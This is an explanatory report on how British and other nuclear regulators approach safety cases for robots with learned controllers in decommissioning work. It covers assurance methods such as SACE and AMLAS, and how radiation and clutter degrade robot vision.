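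ONR and the Environment Agency do not specify whether a failure probability of 1 applies to every move, every task or every year. If it means one certain failure a year, F is 0.001, a tenth of the figure based on the controller's error rate. An assumption meant to be cautious would then make the robot look safer. A licensee would need to state which reading it had used.

In a more useful reading, which doesn't rely on frequencies, the designers assume that the controller will at some point issue the worst command the arm can carry out, and they make sure the glovebox survives it. This fits the main engineering change that the sandbox participants proposed for autonomous operation, which was to replace the ordinary glovebox with a containment strong enough to withstand any force the arm could produce in a fault. For Sellafield's old gloveboxes, using a weaker arm would be more realistic than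 reinforcing the walls.

One objection to this rule is that a licensee gets no credit for a better controller. A controller that errs once in a million moves receives the same treatment as one that errs once in a hundred, so a developer has less reason to pay for the improvement. If the extra protection does not fit into an old glovebox, the project may stall while people go on working through the gloves, which would prolong the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

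Under the ALARP principle (that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable), the licensee has to weigh the risk of using the robot against the risk of carrying on without it. Adelard accepts that removing a person from radiation could justify an AI system even if it does the job no better than the person. This argument is strongest when a failure would do negligible harm and recovering from it would be no more dangerous than doing the task without AI. If someone has to enter a contaminated cell to free a jammed arm, the benefit may disappear.

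In British nuclear safety analysis, engineers make pessimistic assumptions when they decide what protection a plant needs and use best estimates when they calculate its overall risk. A licensee could assume total failure when designing the force limiter, then use trial results when comparing the learned arm with other options. ALARP allows this comparison in principle, but regulators have no accepted method for turning trial results into a reliability figure, and figures for the harm of manual work are also hard to find.

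Teleoperation already keeps workers' hands out of the glovebox, so delaying approval of a learned controller does limited harm. The delay does more harm where joystick control is too slow or clumsy to clear the waste.

### What changed by 2026

ONR ran a second sandbox from September 2025 to March 2026 with the Environment Agency, other regulators and four nuclear companies, including Sellafield Ltd. One group looked at software that finds defects in X-ray images of welds. The other looked at characterising waste, including separating intermediate-level from low-level items, which is much closer to the use of robots in decommissioning.

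ONR reports that the discussions revealed no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing rules, but that the information was limited and safety would depend on the detailed design. ONR called the British framework "well-suited" to AI when it announced the results, and repeated that the findings were not a formal regulatory position. ONR was also judging its own framework, in a project intended to accelerate the use of AI. The government wants faster adoption too. In March 2026 it accepted a review's recommendation for a programme to spread digital technology, including AI, through the nuclear industry.

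Every example behind the 2026 finding used a fixed model trained by supervised learning to do one task with images. None used a learned controller to move an arm. In some examples the AI had little effect on safety, because later steps would catch many of its mistakes. A classifier whose choices are checked by a radiation detector is much easier to accept than a controller that could push an arm through a glovebox wall, so the finding cannot simply be applied to the robot in the 2023 exercise.

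The second sandbox added an option for AI systems whose reliability is very uncertain. The licensee can begin with strict controls, record how often the system errs, and remove controls that prove unnecessary. The plant has to be flexible enough to allow this, so designers need to plan for it from the start. The 2026 report neither repeats nor withdraws the advice to assume failure, but relaxing controls gradually would give an accurate system some credit for its reliability, whereas a fixed failure probability of 1 gives it none.

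ONR's research has progressed less. In its summary of the work published in 2026, ONR acknowledges that researchers have not yet found a suitable way to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. It is more hopeful about systems that combine AI with other technology, and now sees "indications" that good system design may be enough in some applications. It does not name those applications, so its view gives a reason to attempt a safety case but does not set a precedent for one.

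Adelard describes three arguments that a licensee could combine: that the plant tolerates any failure of the AI, that other equipment or people prevent the failure from causing harm, and that the AI removes a larger risk than it creates. For a robotic glovebox, strong walls would support the first argument, a force limiter the second, and lower doses to workers the third.

The British documents agree with one another partly because the same people worked on them. Adelard produced both the imaginary safety case for the 2023 sandbox and the 2026 research. In 2021 it advised ONR that the Safety Assessment Principles were strong but that the guidance beneath them would need interpretation for AI. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) still proposed a programme of work to support effective regulation. Research for the Environment Agency in 2024 found no significant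 problem with permit conditions, though some of the agency's principles might need minor changes for clarity.

### The British, American and Canadian paper

In September 2024, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published a joint paper on artificial intelligence with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. It contains high-level principles and does not create new legal requirements. The three regulators recommend starting from established engineering practice, then considering human factors, the design of the whole system, its management over its lifetime, and the documents that support the case for using the system.

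The paper also has a four-box grid, with how much autonomy the AI has on one axis and how serious the consequences of its failure would be on the other. The decommissioning examples below are not the regulators' own.

| | Less serious consequences | More serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Software suggests a label for an item of clean scrap, and a person decides | Software advises a person whether a can contains plutonium |
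| More autonomy | A learned arm sorts inactive test objects inside a strong enclosure | A learned arm handles plutonium in an old glovebox |

The same software can fall into different categories of autonomy and consequence, depending on how it is used. If engineers put a robot arm that handles plutonium inside a containment it cannot break, a collision has less serious consequences, but the arm is just as autonomous. If they keep the old glovebox and require a person to approve every movement, the arm is less autonomous, but a wrongly approved movement can still cause a leak.

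ONR wants the industry to start with uses that involve low autonomy and low consequences, then move gradually towards moderate levels of both. Adelard similarly recommends developing assurance methods for systems with limited control before attempting full autonomy. It would restrict fully autonomous systems to work with no safety significance or to places where physical limits keep every possible action safe, such as an enclosed space.

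World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* reports that the three regulators see advantages in AI that can do dangerous tasks in place of workers. They also mention that AI could improve quickly through dynamic retraining on new information, but this fits poorly with the British sandboxes. Participants in 2023 advised locking the algorithm and controlling any modifications, and the 2026 exercise left out continuous learning.

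### Requirements in other countries

In the United States, the Department of Energy oversees safety at its own legacy sites, such as Idaho and WIPP, while the NRC licenses commercial reactors, including those being dismantled. Under the department's nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR Part 830, a contractor must prepare a documented safety analysis for a facility with significant nuclear hazards, and the department must approve it. Equipment that protects the public generally counts as "safety class", while equipment that mainly protects workers or adds another layer of defence counts as "safety significant". This resembles the British approach of matching equipment to consequences. Before changing the facility, the contractor must check whether the change goes beyond the approved analysis, and replacing a joystick with a learned controller could well do so.

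The NRC's plan for regulating AI describes levels of autonomy similar to Adelard's, from software that supplies information to software that acts without a person. The plan guides the regulator's preparations and does not set an approval standard for a robot arm. The NRC's wider rules are also changing, because a presidential order of May 2025 gave it 18 months to complete a broad revision.

In Japan, the Nuclear Regulation Authority treats Fukushima Daiichi as a special case. TEPCO works under an implementation plan, and the authority must approve both the plan and changes to it. This suits a wrecked plant where some ordinary reactor rules cannot apply, but it also makes each decision largely specific to that site. TEPCO's published descriptions of its arm and tool-changing robot mention no learned component, so they offer no Japanese precedent for approving one.

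The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that countries can adopt into their own law, but it does not license robots. Its *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* is a broad introduction to uses, data and management. In April 2026, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) said a follow-up on safety and security was still in preparation.

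The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". That phrase fits a model that keeps learning during use better than a fixed one. The requirement could apply to a learned system that stops an arm when a person comes near, but a learned component that only chooses a grasp may have no safety function and so fall outside it.

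The regulation also exempts machinery designed for or used in a nuclear installation if compliance could undermine the installation's nuclear safety. A manufacturer may therefore need a machinery assessment for an arm it sells to ordinary factories, while the nuclear version falls under national nuclear rules. A machinery certificate could support a nuclear safety case, but machinery tests would not show whether the arm can breach a particular glovebox or push plutonium into a critical shape.

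## How is the safety case for a robot with learned parts built?

Most British nuclear safety cases have a structure called claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the arm cannot break the glovebox window". Evidence is the material that supports it, such as test records, calculations and inspection reports. The argument is a written explanation of why that evidence is enough, which lets other people check the reasoning. For example, a hundred successful trial runs support the claim about the window only if they included the positions and speeds at which the arm could hit it.

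Adelard drew up a mock case of this kind for the 2023 sandbox run by ONR and the Environment Agency. Its top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Nobody can test "acceptably safe" directly, so Adelard substituted a claim that people can test: the system meets a written set of requirements. The substitution works only if a system that meets the requirements really is acceptably safe. Adelard also separated the system's performance at the start from its performance later on, which left three claims to support:

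- the requirements are sufficient;
- the system meets them at first;
- the system goes on meeting them.

ONR used the same three claims in its second sandbox, which ended in 2026. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an international body, also built a mock case in its project on AI that monitors nuclear power plants in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). None of these exercises led to permission to use a robot.

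### Finding the hazards

Requirements can be sufficient only if the team has found the hazards. A widely used method for finding them is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s. A team goes through the design step by step and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each intended action. If an arm should move 200 millimetres to the left, "more" means that it moves too far and "reverse" means that it moves to the right. The team records what could cause each deviation, what would follow, and what protection the design needs.

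Functional failure analysis is quicker and can start earlier, because it needs only a list of what the system should do. For each function, the team considers what happens if it is absent, happens at the wrong time, or is done incorrectly. A gripper that should release an object might never let go, let go in mid-air, or open only halfway.

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) adapts HAZOP to computer-based systems. Analysts follow the information that passes between parts of the system and use guide words to consider whether each item could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. This suits a robot with learned parts, since a correct position that arrives half a second late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which adapts the guide words for robots, recommends using SHARD during design rather than as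 an audit afterwards.

The same paper acknowledges that the results depend on how creatively the analysts apply the guide words. This is a reason to involve several people with different expertise, as Mulvana and colleagues advise. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes trials of another HAZOP variant on three robots, in which one analyst worked through the deviations at one stage and a colleague then revised the results. A nuclear team would also want someone who knows the glovebox and someone who understands how the learned component fails.

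### From "arm moves too far" to a measurable limit

A HAZOP team might record the deviation "arm moves too far towards the window". The cause might be an error in the vision system, too large a step from a learned controller, or a late stop command. The consequence could be a hole in the containment. "The arm shall not move too far" is a poor requirement because it sets no limit that a tester can measure.

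The engineers can start with force. In this invented example, the window withstands 400 newtons, and they allow the arm a quarter of that, 100 newtons. Limiting the motors to 100 newtons would not be enough, because a moving arm also has momentum. If an arm with effective mass m hits a window of stiffness k at speed v, the peak force from its momentum is roughly

F = v√(km)

With m = 10 kilograms and k = 100,000 newtons per metre, F is 1,000 newtons for each metre per second of speed. The arm must therefore move slower than 0.1 metres per second to keep the impact below 100 newtons. The motors could add to this force, so a real calculation would include them.

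The arm also needs room to stop. If the control system takes time t to react and the arm then slows at a constant rate a, it travels a distance

d = vt + v²/2a

At 0.1 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a slowing rate of 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance d is 15 millimetres. If the measured position could be wrong by 10 millimetres, the arm must start to stop at least 25 millimetres from the window, so the engineers might set the limit at 30 millimetres.

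The vague hazard has become two specific requirements. The arm must never exceed 0.1 metres per second, and it must receive a stop command whenever any part of it appears to be within 30 millimetres of the window. Stopping at that distance should prevent contact, and the speed limit should make contact survivable if the stop fails.

Engineers can measure the position of a fixed window once, but a loose can may be anywhere on the glovebox floor, so the robot has to locate it with a camera. The 10-millimetre allowance for position error then becomes a requirement on the learned vision system. The University of York has published two methods for building safety cases, SACE for the whole robot and AMLAS for its learned component.

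### SACE for the whole robot

SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) has eight stages, which a team carries out alongside ordinary safety engineering:

1. Describe where the robot will work, what it may do by itself and which situations it will meet.
2. Examine each decision the robot makes and identify the situations in which a wrong choice could cause harm.
3. Write rules for the whole robot that would prevent that harm, including a narrower range of tasks for when a part has failed.
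4. Turn these rules into safety requirements for the parts of the system.
5. Show that the design can meet the requirements.
6. Look for failures that the design itself could introduce, and deal with them.
7. Plan for the robot to meet conditions outside those described at the start.
8. Verify that the finished system meets its requirements.

The SACE team hands over to AMLAS in the fourth stage, when a requirement falls on a learned component. The team continues with the rest of the robot and later adds the evidence about the learned component to the safety case for the whole system.

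Mulvana and colleagues applied SACE to their glovebox with two robot arms and hypothetical learned decision-making. They derived requirements from the hazards of an arm striking its own mounting frame and grasping with the wrong gripper. The arm must keep a "safe separation" from the frame while travelling and make sure the correct gripper is attached. "Safe separation" still needs a number, which would take a calculation like the one for the window. The team noted that the separation requirement could lead to requirements for the vision system, which AMLAS would then cover.

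The full robot had too many possible activities for the project to analyse, so the team kept four: travelling to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying an object. It excluded passing items out of the glovebox without human help, which it knew to be hazardous but did not consider feasible with current technology.

By the time of the 2024 paper, the project was about 40% complete. The team had finished the first two stages and written some requirements for the third, so the work does not show whether a complete SACE case would satisfy a regulator. The team expected that the additional safety case would at first roughly double the time spent on safety assurance. SACE gave no guidance on how to confirm that a team had considered every relevant environmental condition, so the team relied on peer review.

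The paper's team concluded that SACE can't be applied after the hardware is chosen or the system is built, because the analysis should shape the design. Yet the team's own hardware already existed, and they suggested that using information about the hardware early could reduce the number of scenarios to analyse. The lesson is hard to apply to old gloveboxes like those at Sellafield, which will nearly always predate the analysis. A team there could still change the arm, the task or the degree of autonomy, but might find no acceptable combination.

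The paper was not a fully independent trial of SACE either, because two of its six authors belonged to the York programme that developed the method. One of them, Richard Hawkins, is first author of the SACE guidance.

### AMLAS for the learned component

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) divides the work on a learned component into six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates AMLAS with software that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

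1. Scoping. The team records what the component does, which system and surroundings it works in, and which safety requirements apply to it. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres, report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames, and place a real sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. Requirements. The team translates these into measures that developers can apply to the model. The example uses "mean average precision", a score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors in location, and requires at least 0.90. The detector must keep that score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.
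3. Data. The team specifies and collects data that are relevant to the intended use, accurate, complete and balanced between the categories. It separates the data for developing the model from the data for verifying it.
4. Learning. Developers train candidate models and justify their choice.
5. Verification. The team tests the chosen model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. Deployment. The team checks that the component still meets the original safety requirements once it is part of the real system.

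Each stage has a template for part of the safety argument, with blanks for project details. Teams can also return to earlier stages. For example, if verification shows that the detector fails in fog, they can revise the requirement, collect more foggy images and train again.

For the loose can in the glovebox, scoping would supply the requirement to locate the can to within 10 millimetres. The second stage would set the ranges of lighting, window scratches and clutter over which that accuracy must hold. The data would then need to include dim images taken through scratched windows and images of cans partly hidden behind other objects.

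The second stage's translation of requirements into a score is a weak point. A detector could reach a mean average precision of 0.90 while finding only about nine signs in ten, short of the 95% originally required. Paterson and colleagues recognise that the team must show that the chosen score satisfies all the original requirements. A glovebox team might do better to keep the worst position error as a separate requirement, because a good average can hide a single error large enough to send an arm into a can.

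AMLAS also assumes that the wider safety analysis identified the right requirements. If the SACE team never considered loose cans, even a perfect AMLAS case for the vision system will not correct the omission.

AMLAS mainly covers fixed models trained by supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it for components that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as its example. According to the paper, the reward chosen during the learning stage influences which situations the software explores, and so changes the data that the previous stage was meant to settle. The team may therefore have to reconsider the data each time it changes the reward. A learned glovebox arm, such as the one York's researchers studied, would raise the same difficulty.

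### The storage-pond robot

In *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, Anderson and Dennis (2023) outlined a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a spent nuclear fuel pond more than 10 metres deep. The robot uses a learned image classifier to navigate. They concentrated on one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents, which they assumed would cause a dose of less than 2 millisieverts. They gave two alternative arguments that the risk is acceptable.

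One argument relies on a physical guard. Whiskers around the robot press small switches when they touch something, and the switches cut power to the propellers. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a site could use this argument now, because the guard is simple enough for engineers to predict its behaviour and estimate its reliability. The safety claim does not depend on the image classifier. However, the robot cannot steer away from an obstacle once the guard has cut the power.

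The quality of the controller still matters when there is a guard. If the robot keeps bumping into things, the switches may wear out, or an operator may learn to ignore the guard or disable it. Anderson and Dennis therefore want a minimal claim that the controller will not trigger the guard too often.

In the other argument, the robot could take evasive action. Either the image classifier or a separate collision sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, could trigger it, so the sensor could detect an obstacle that the classifier missed. A program with hand-written rules would choose the action. Engineers could verify those rules by model checking, in which software systematically explores the states a program can reach and looks for any that violate a stated property. A timer would stop the robot if the program took too long.

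Anderson and Dennis make no claim about the classifier's reliability here either. They consider this approach feasible in the medium term but not yet available, mainly because it lacks suitable programming languages and tools. The framework they describe is academic software that depends on Java, which they consider a poor basis for safety-critical control.

The case has gaps that a real licensee would need to fill. Some of its boxes are placeholders because the robot does not exist. Anderson and Dennis also assume that an earlier comparison of options has shown that an autonomous robot is necessary. That comparison may be one of the hardest parts to justify under ALARP. The physical guard is also easier to justify in a pond than in a glovebox, because cutting power to the propellers leaves a small robot in the water, while a stopped arm may be unsafe.

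### Keeping the case valid after installation

A safety case that is sound at first may not hold a year later, because the robot, its surroundings and its work all change. Participants in the 2023 sandbox advised freezing the learned model, but this removes only one source of change. ONR and the Environment Agency note that hardware changes can alter how a digital system rounds numbers or times its actions. A new processor might therefore cause the model to classify a borderline object as a cable instead of a pipe, even with the same weights.

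The training data need similar control. Participants wanted them in the configuration records, the formal list of the versions that make up the approved system. They also wanted the data to keep representing the operating envelope, including its unusual cases. The envelope is the range of conditions for which tests have shown that the system works. If an engineer later finds that 200 images were mislabeled, the records should show which models were trained on them.

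Some tests that manufacturers normally run at the factory may have to take place at the nuclear site, because lighting and temperature affect a learned system and a factory may not reproduce them accurately. For a new glovebox, engineers can do these site acceptance tests before any radioactive material arrives. For an old one, they may need to run the riskiest tests in a replica, then gentler tests in the real glovebox.

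Equipment also ages. Engineers often put a sleeve over a robot arm in an old glovebox to limit contamination and maintain the containment, but performance becomes more likely to decline the longer a robot spends near radioactive material, according to *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). If wear halves the arm's maximum deceleration in the window example, its stopping distance rises from 15 to 20 millimetres. Adding the 10 millimetres of possible position error uses up the entire 30-millimetre limit. If the reaction time also grows from 0.1 to 0.15 seconds, the arm could touch the window even though the learned controller has not changed.

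Staff could detect this drift by having the arm make the same test movement every morning and measuring where it stops, and by showing the camera a fixed set of reference objects. These tests should cover the extremes of the operating envelope, since a system can still do well on easy objects after it has begun to fail on difficult ones. Participants in the sandbox wanted separate equipment to monitor drift and put the system into a safe state or slow mode if it leaves its permitted range. They also found a possible gap in good practice for inspecting, maintaining and testing AI systems.

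### How much to test again

ONR wants licensees to define a way of judging how a change affects inputs, data quality, the model's behaviour and later safety functions. It does not expect complete revalidation after every change. The examples below, which are not ONR's, show how a licensee might apply this to a glovebox robot.

| Change | Possible revalidation |
|---|---|
| An identical replacement motor | Repeat the movement, stopping and force tests |
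| A different camera or lamp | Recalibrate, then repeat the vision tests and the movements that depend on them |
| A model retrained for a new type of waste | Verify the whole model again, including on old waste, then test the complete robot |
| A move to another site | Reassess the whole safety case and repeat the site acceptance tests |

Partial revalidation saves time, but it relies on the licensee to judge how much of the system a change can affect. This is easier to assess for a motor than for a neural network, whose weights together determine its output.

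The licensee may also depend on a supplier that treats its data or software as trade secrets. ONR recommends dealing with this early and having secure, traceable procedures for updates. Otherwise a routine software update could invalidate the safety case without the licensee knowing.

When an AI system moves to another use, ONR expects the licensee to reassess its safety case and validate it again. General lessons from the earlier use can speed up this work. For example, a team that learned how reflections confuse a camera at one site can look for reflections at the next, but it cannot reuse the first site's error rate. Fewer of these lessons may apply if the new use gives the AI a larger part in decisions.

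### Licence conditions and continuous learning

Two standard conditions in a British nuclear site licence are especially relevant to changes. Licence Condition 22 requires the licensee to control modifications and experiments that may affect safety, with scrutiny that depends on their importance. Licence Condition 24 requires staff to follow written operating instructions for work that may affect safety. A frozen model fits both conditions fairly well, because the licensee can treat a new version as a modification, assess it, and update the instructions before staff use it.

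A continuously learning model has no such pause between versions. In a simple form of learning, the software changes its weights w after each new item x by

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − η∇L(wₙ, xₙ)

where L measures the error, ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of each change. Tests before installation examine w₀. After 20 items, the weights depend on what those items were and the order in which they arrived. With only ten kinds of item there are already 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a slightly different camera image would add more.

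Adelard concludes that a safety case for a self-learning system would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which is likely infeasible in most cases. Participants in the 2023 sandbox thought such systems could challenge the existing guidance on both licence conditions, because each update might count as a modification and existing instructions might not suit the changed behaviour. They accepted that a self-learning system could serve as an aid with no safety role, but doubted that anyone could justify using it for safe operation.

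A licensee can get much of the benefit of continuous learning by retraining the model offline. The robot then adapts more slowly, and the licensee has to pay for repeated testing, but these drawbacks seem acceptable for a robot near plutonium. A licensee could also place a continuously learning robot inside an enclosure that it cannot damage, although the robot could still learn to put waste in the wrong container.

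### Can a tidy argument hide weak evidence?

Critics of safety cases object that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. A neat diagram can then make their argument more convincing than it deserves to be. For example, a British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it was lost in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious dangers.

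Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing a safety argument inappropriately can be dangerous, and they offer explicit templates partly to reduce that risk. But a team can still fill in every AMLAS template with data that poorly represent the real glovebox, and easily produce a safety case that looks complete. Mulvana and colleagues found that SACE required the team to validate the output of each stage but gave no specific guidance on how to do it.

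Defenders reply that a written structure makes weaknesses easier to find than they might be in a report of several hundred pages without one. In the diagrams that York's methods use, a special symbol marks claims that still lack support, and any reader can see the placeholders in the pond-robot case. Teams can also add a separate argument for trusting a particular piece of evidence, for example by explaining why the test images resemble those from the real camera.

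This reply is persuasive only if someone outside the team looks for the gaps and has the power to stop the project. Mulvana and colleagues suggest that a panel of independent assessors from the customer and the regulator carry out the assurance steps in each part of SACE. The panel would need to see the failed tests and rejected models as well as the final results. The panel could also require the team to state, before testing, which results would make the team withdraw a claim. For the glovebox window, such a result might be a single run in which the arm passed the 30-millimetre limit without receiving a stop command.

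## What do radiation and clutter do to the images a robot relies on?

The invented glovebox in the last section needed a vision system that could locate a loose can to within 10 millimetres. Image quality limits how accurately the system can do this. Radiation adds false marks to an image and gradually wears out the camera. Clutter hides the can or changes its apparent shape.

### Specks and lasting damage

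Most robot cameras contain a CMOS sensor, which is a grid of silicon pixels. Light striking a pixel frees electrons, and the camera's electronics convert their charge into a brightness value. A gamma ray, which carries far more energy than visible light, can pass through the camera's casing and knock an electron loose in or near a pixel. That electron frees many more along its path. Their charge is indistinguishable from charge freed by light, so a bright speck appears in the image.

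The number of specks depends mainly on the dose rate at that moment. Lasting damage depends mainly on the total dose since the camera was new. Dose is the radiation energy a material absorbs, and its unit is the gray (Gy), one joule per kilogram. At a constant dose rate R, the total dose after time t is

D = Rt

so five hours at 10 Gy/h gives 50 Gy. The sieverts in workers' dose limits also take account of biological harm, but for gamma rays the two numbers are about the same.

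In *Gamma-Induced Image Degradation Analysis of Robot Vision Sensor for Autonomous Inspection*, Khanam, Aslam and colleagues (2021) compared the effects of dose rate and accumulated dose on a Raspberry Pi camera, a cheap model that a robot had already carried at Sellafield. They covered the lens and exposed the camera to gamma rays from cobalt-60 in five periods of 50 Gy each, at 120, 180, 240, 180 and 120 Gy/h. The false signal rose and fell with the dose rate. It was slightly stronger in the last period than in the first, at the same dose rate, so the accumulated dose had some effect too.

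In other covered cameras of the same model, 8% of pixels exceeded half of full brightness at 33 Gy/h, and 47% at 180 Gy/h. However, these exposures lasted 1.3 seconds, and a video frame of 1/25 of a second would collect about a thirtieth of the charge.

In *Gamma-ray Image Noise Generation Using Energy-Image Converter Based on Image Histogram*, Komatsu, Woo and colleagues filmed at 12 frames a second beside a cobalt-60 source and recorded specks a few pixels wide. They also tried a simple model that turns random pixels white. It matched the real images best when it whitened 1.0% of pixels at 104 Gy/h and 2.5% at 501 Gy/h. If the share falls roughly in proportion to the dose rate below 104 Gy/h, about one pixel in 10,000 would be white at 1 Gy/h.

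Radiation degrades the dark parts of an image most. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Video Monitoring Application of CMOS 4T-PPD-APS Under γ-ray Radiation*, filmed black and white stripes with a Sony sensor. Specks appeared mainly on the black stripes, and on the white ones only at dose rates above 234 Gy/h. A white pixel is near its maximum value and has little room for extra charge. The stripes did not blur, but the test box was several times brighter than a typical office, so this result may not hold in the many nuclear cells that are dim.

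Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Nuclear Radiation Degradation Study on HD Camera Based on CMOS Image Sensor*, exposed five industrial cameras to radiation for eight hours each, at dose rates of 1 to 100 Gy/h. The signal-to-noise ratio fell by less than 5 decibels (a factor of about 1.8) at 10 Gy/h, and much further at 20 Gy/h and above. The ratio changed little over the eight hours, which suggests that dose rate was the main cause of the drop, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not separate the effects of dose rate and total dose.

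Gamma rays do lasting damage by leaving trapped charge in the chip's insulating layers, which raises the dark current, the signal a pixel produces without any light. Neutrons do much of their damage by knocking silicon atoms out of place. The resulting defects can leak so much charge that a pixel stays bright in every frame. *Effects of Hot Pixels on Pixel Performance* describes such hot pixels in sensors bombarded with protons, which displace atoms in a similar way. The hot pixels made little difference in good light but mattered for dim targets.

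Ordinary cameras vary widely in how much they can take:

| Equipment | Total dose | Effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony video sensor | 50 Gy | Dark current begins to rise in the worst pixels | Xu and colleagues |
| The same sensor | Above 150 Gy | Dark current rises sharply in several pixels | Xu and colleagues |
| Cameras in two earlier tests | 141–224 Gy | Cameras fail | Komatsu and colleagues |
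| Industrial camera at 100 Gy/h | About 800 Gy | No picture after about eight hours | Wang and colleagues |
| Sensor in an earlier test at 30 Gy/h | 1,549 Gy | Sensor works up to this dose | Khanam and colleagues |

Radiation also turns ordinary lens glass brown, which dims the image and shifts its colours. Wang and colleagues used a lens that resists browning, so a camera with a standard lens may perform worse than theirs did.

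A camera that fails at 141 Gy would last about 16 years at 0.001 Gy/h and 141 hours at 1 Gy/h. It would last 16 minutes at 540 Gy/h, roughly the level Khanam and colleagues cite for the inside of a wrecked Fukushima reactor. In a plutonium glovebox, most of the radiation is alpha particles, which a thin cover stops. Specks are therefore likely to be a minor problem in many gloveboxes and a serious one near spent fuel or melted reactor cores.

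### Depth cameras and laser scanners

A robot also needs to know how far away things are. Lidar measures this by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. *Radiation Hardened LIDAR Sensor* (Jonasson, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the electronics in ordinary lidar begin to fail at around 100 Gy. Earlier robots used lidar successfully in radioactive areas because they stayed for minutes or hours at less than 1 Gy/h.

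*Impact of gamma radiation on range finding sensor performance* compared three types of range sensor under gamma rays. A laser range finder failed abruptly at a low dose, and a sonar unit degraded before it failed. An infrared sensor kept working, but its sensitivity changed with the dose and again after a period at room temperature. It could therefore give a plausible but wrong distance, which is harder to notice than outright failure. Even a small error would use up much of the 10-millimetre allowance in the glovebox example.

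Sensors can also recover from radiation damage. In *Degradation Measurement of Kinect Sensor Under Fast Neutron Beamline*, Khanam, Saha and colleagues found that depth images from a Kinect, a video game camera, stopped getting worse after several hours under fast neutrons. The images later recovered through annealing, in which time or warmth repairs some of the defects in the sensor. A technician who tests a sensor the day after removing it from a cell may therefore find it in better condition than it was during the work.

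### Heaps, dust and glare

Clutter causes errors even when the camera works perfectly. If a glove covers most of a pipe, the software has only a fragment to classify, and if the glove covers all of it, no classifier can find the pipe in that image. When two cans touch, the software may draw one outline around both. The robot may then aim its gripper at the middle of the combined shape, which is the gap between the cans.

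Depth images help only if an object is clearly closer to the camera than whatever lies behind it. *WasteGAN* (2024), a paper on sorting ordinary waste, describes one earlier grasping method as impractical in heavy clutter for this reason. A flat piece of metal on a flat tray is also hard to pick out by depth, though it may be obvious in a colour image.

Dust near the lens reflects the robot's own lamp and makes pale blobs that drift between frames. Mascarich, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robotically Supported Decommissioning of Nuclear Sites*, flew a drone through a dark road tunnel where the rotors stirred up dust and the concrete walls had little visible texture. They synchronised flashing lights with the cameras and combined the images with data from depth and motion sensors. In a glovebox, the lamp can also reflect off the window. Where the reflection drives pixels to their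 maximum value, software cannot recover any detail. Brighter lighting reduces the effect of gamma specks but can make glare and the blobs from dust worse.

Corrosion and breakage cause a different kind of error. A network trained on clean, whole valves learns their outlines and surfaces. Half a valve covered in rust may match neither, so the network may rank "pipe" above "valve" or treat the piece as background.

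Even modest differences between the training images and the workplace can lower a detector's accuracy. *Robotic Waste Sorter with Agile Manipulation and Quickly Trainable Detector* (2021) describes a detector for aluminium cans, glass bottles and plastic bottles. The team adjusted the training images to match the lighting and background of the robot's workplace, which improved detection. That test used three familiar kinds of object indoors, and nuclear waste is far more varied. In Robohub's *Dr Rustam Stolkin and robots that learn* (2017), Stolkin said it was still very unclear how to generate enough training data for complex real environments. *Self-supervised cross-modality learning for uncertainty-aware object detection and recognition* (2024), from his university, still lists a lack of labelled images and waste in random heaps among the difficulties. It argues that the software should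 represent its uncertainty so that the planner can account for it.

### Why a photograph does not show radioactivity

An object's colour and texture depend on how the electrons in its surface reflect light, while its radioactivity comes from the nuclei of its atoms. A steel bolt containing radioactive cobalt-60 looks like one containing non-radioactive cobalt-59 because the two isotopes have the same arrangement of electrons. A classifier may learn that rusty pipes from one building tend to be contaminated, but this pattern reflects that building's history and may not hold for other pipes.

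The specks carry some information about radiation. *Multimodal learning enables instant ionizing radiation alerts on unmodified mobile phones* (2025) reports that their number rises in proportion to the strength of the source. However, a lens does not focus gamma rays, and Xu and colleagues found specks at random across the whole sensor, so a speck on the image of a pipe could come from a can at the other end of the tray. Plutonium may produce hardly any specks.

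Clutter also affects the radiation detectors that a sorting robot needs. A detector held over a heap measures radiation from every item in it, so the robot may have to lift each item away from the others before anyone can classify it as low-level or intermediate-level waste.

### How much accuracy is lost?

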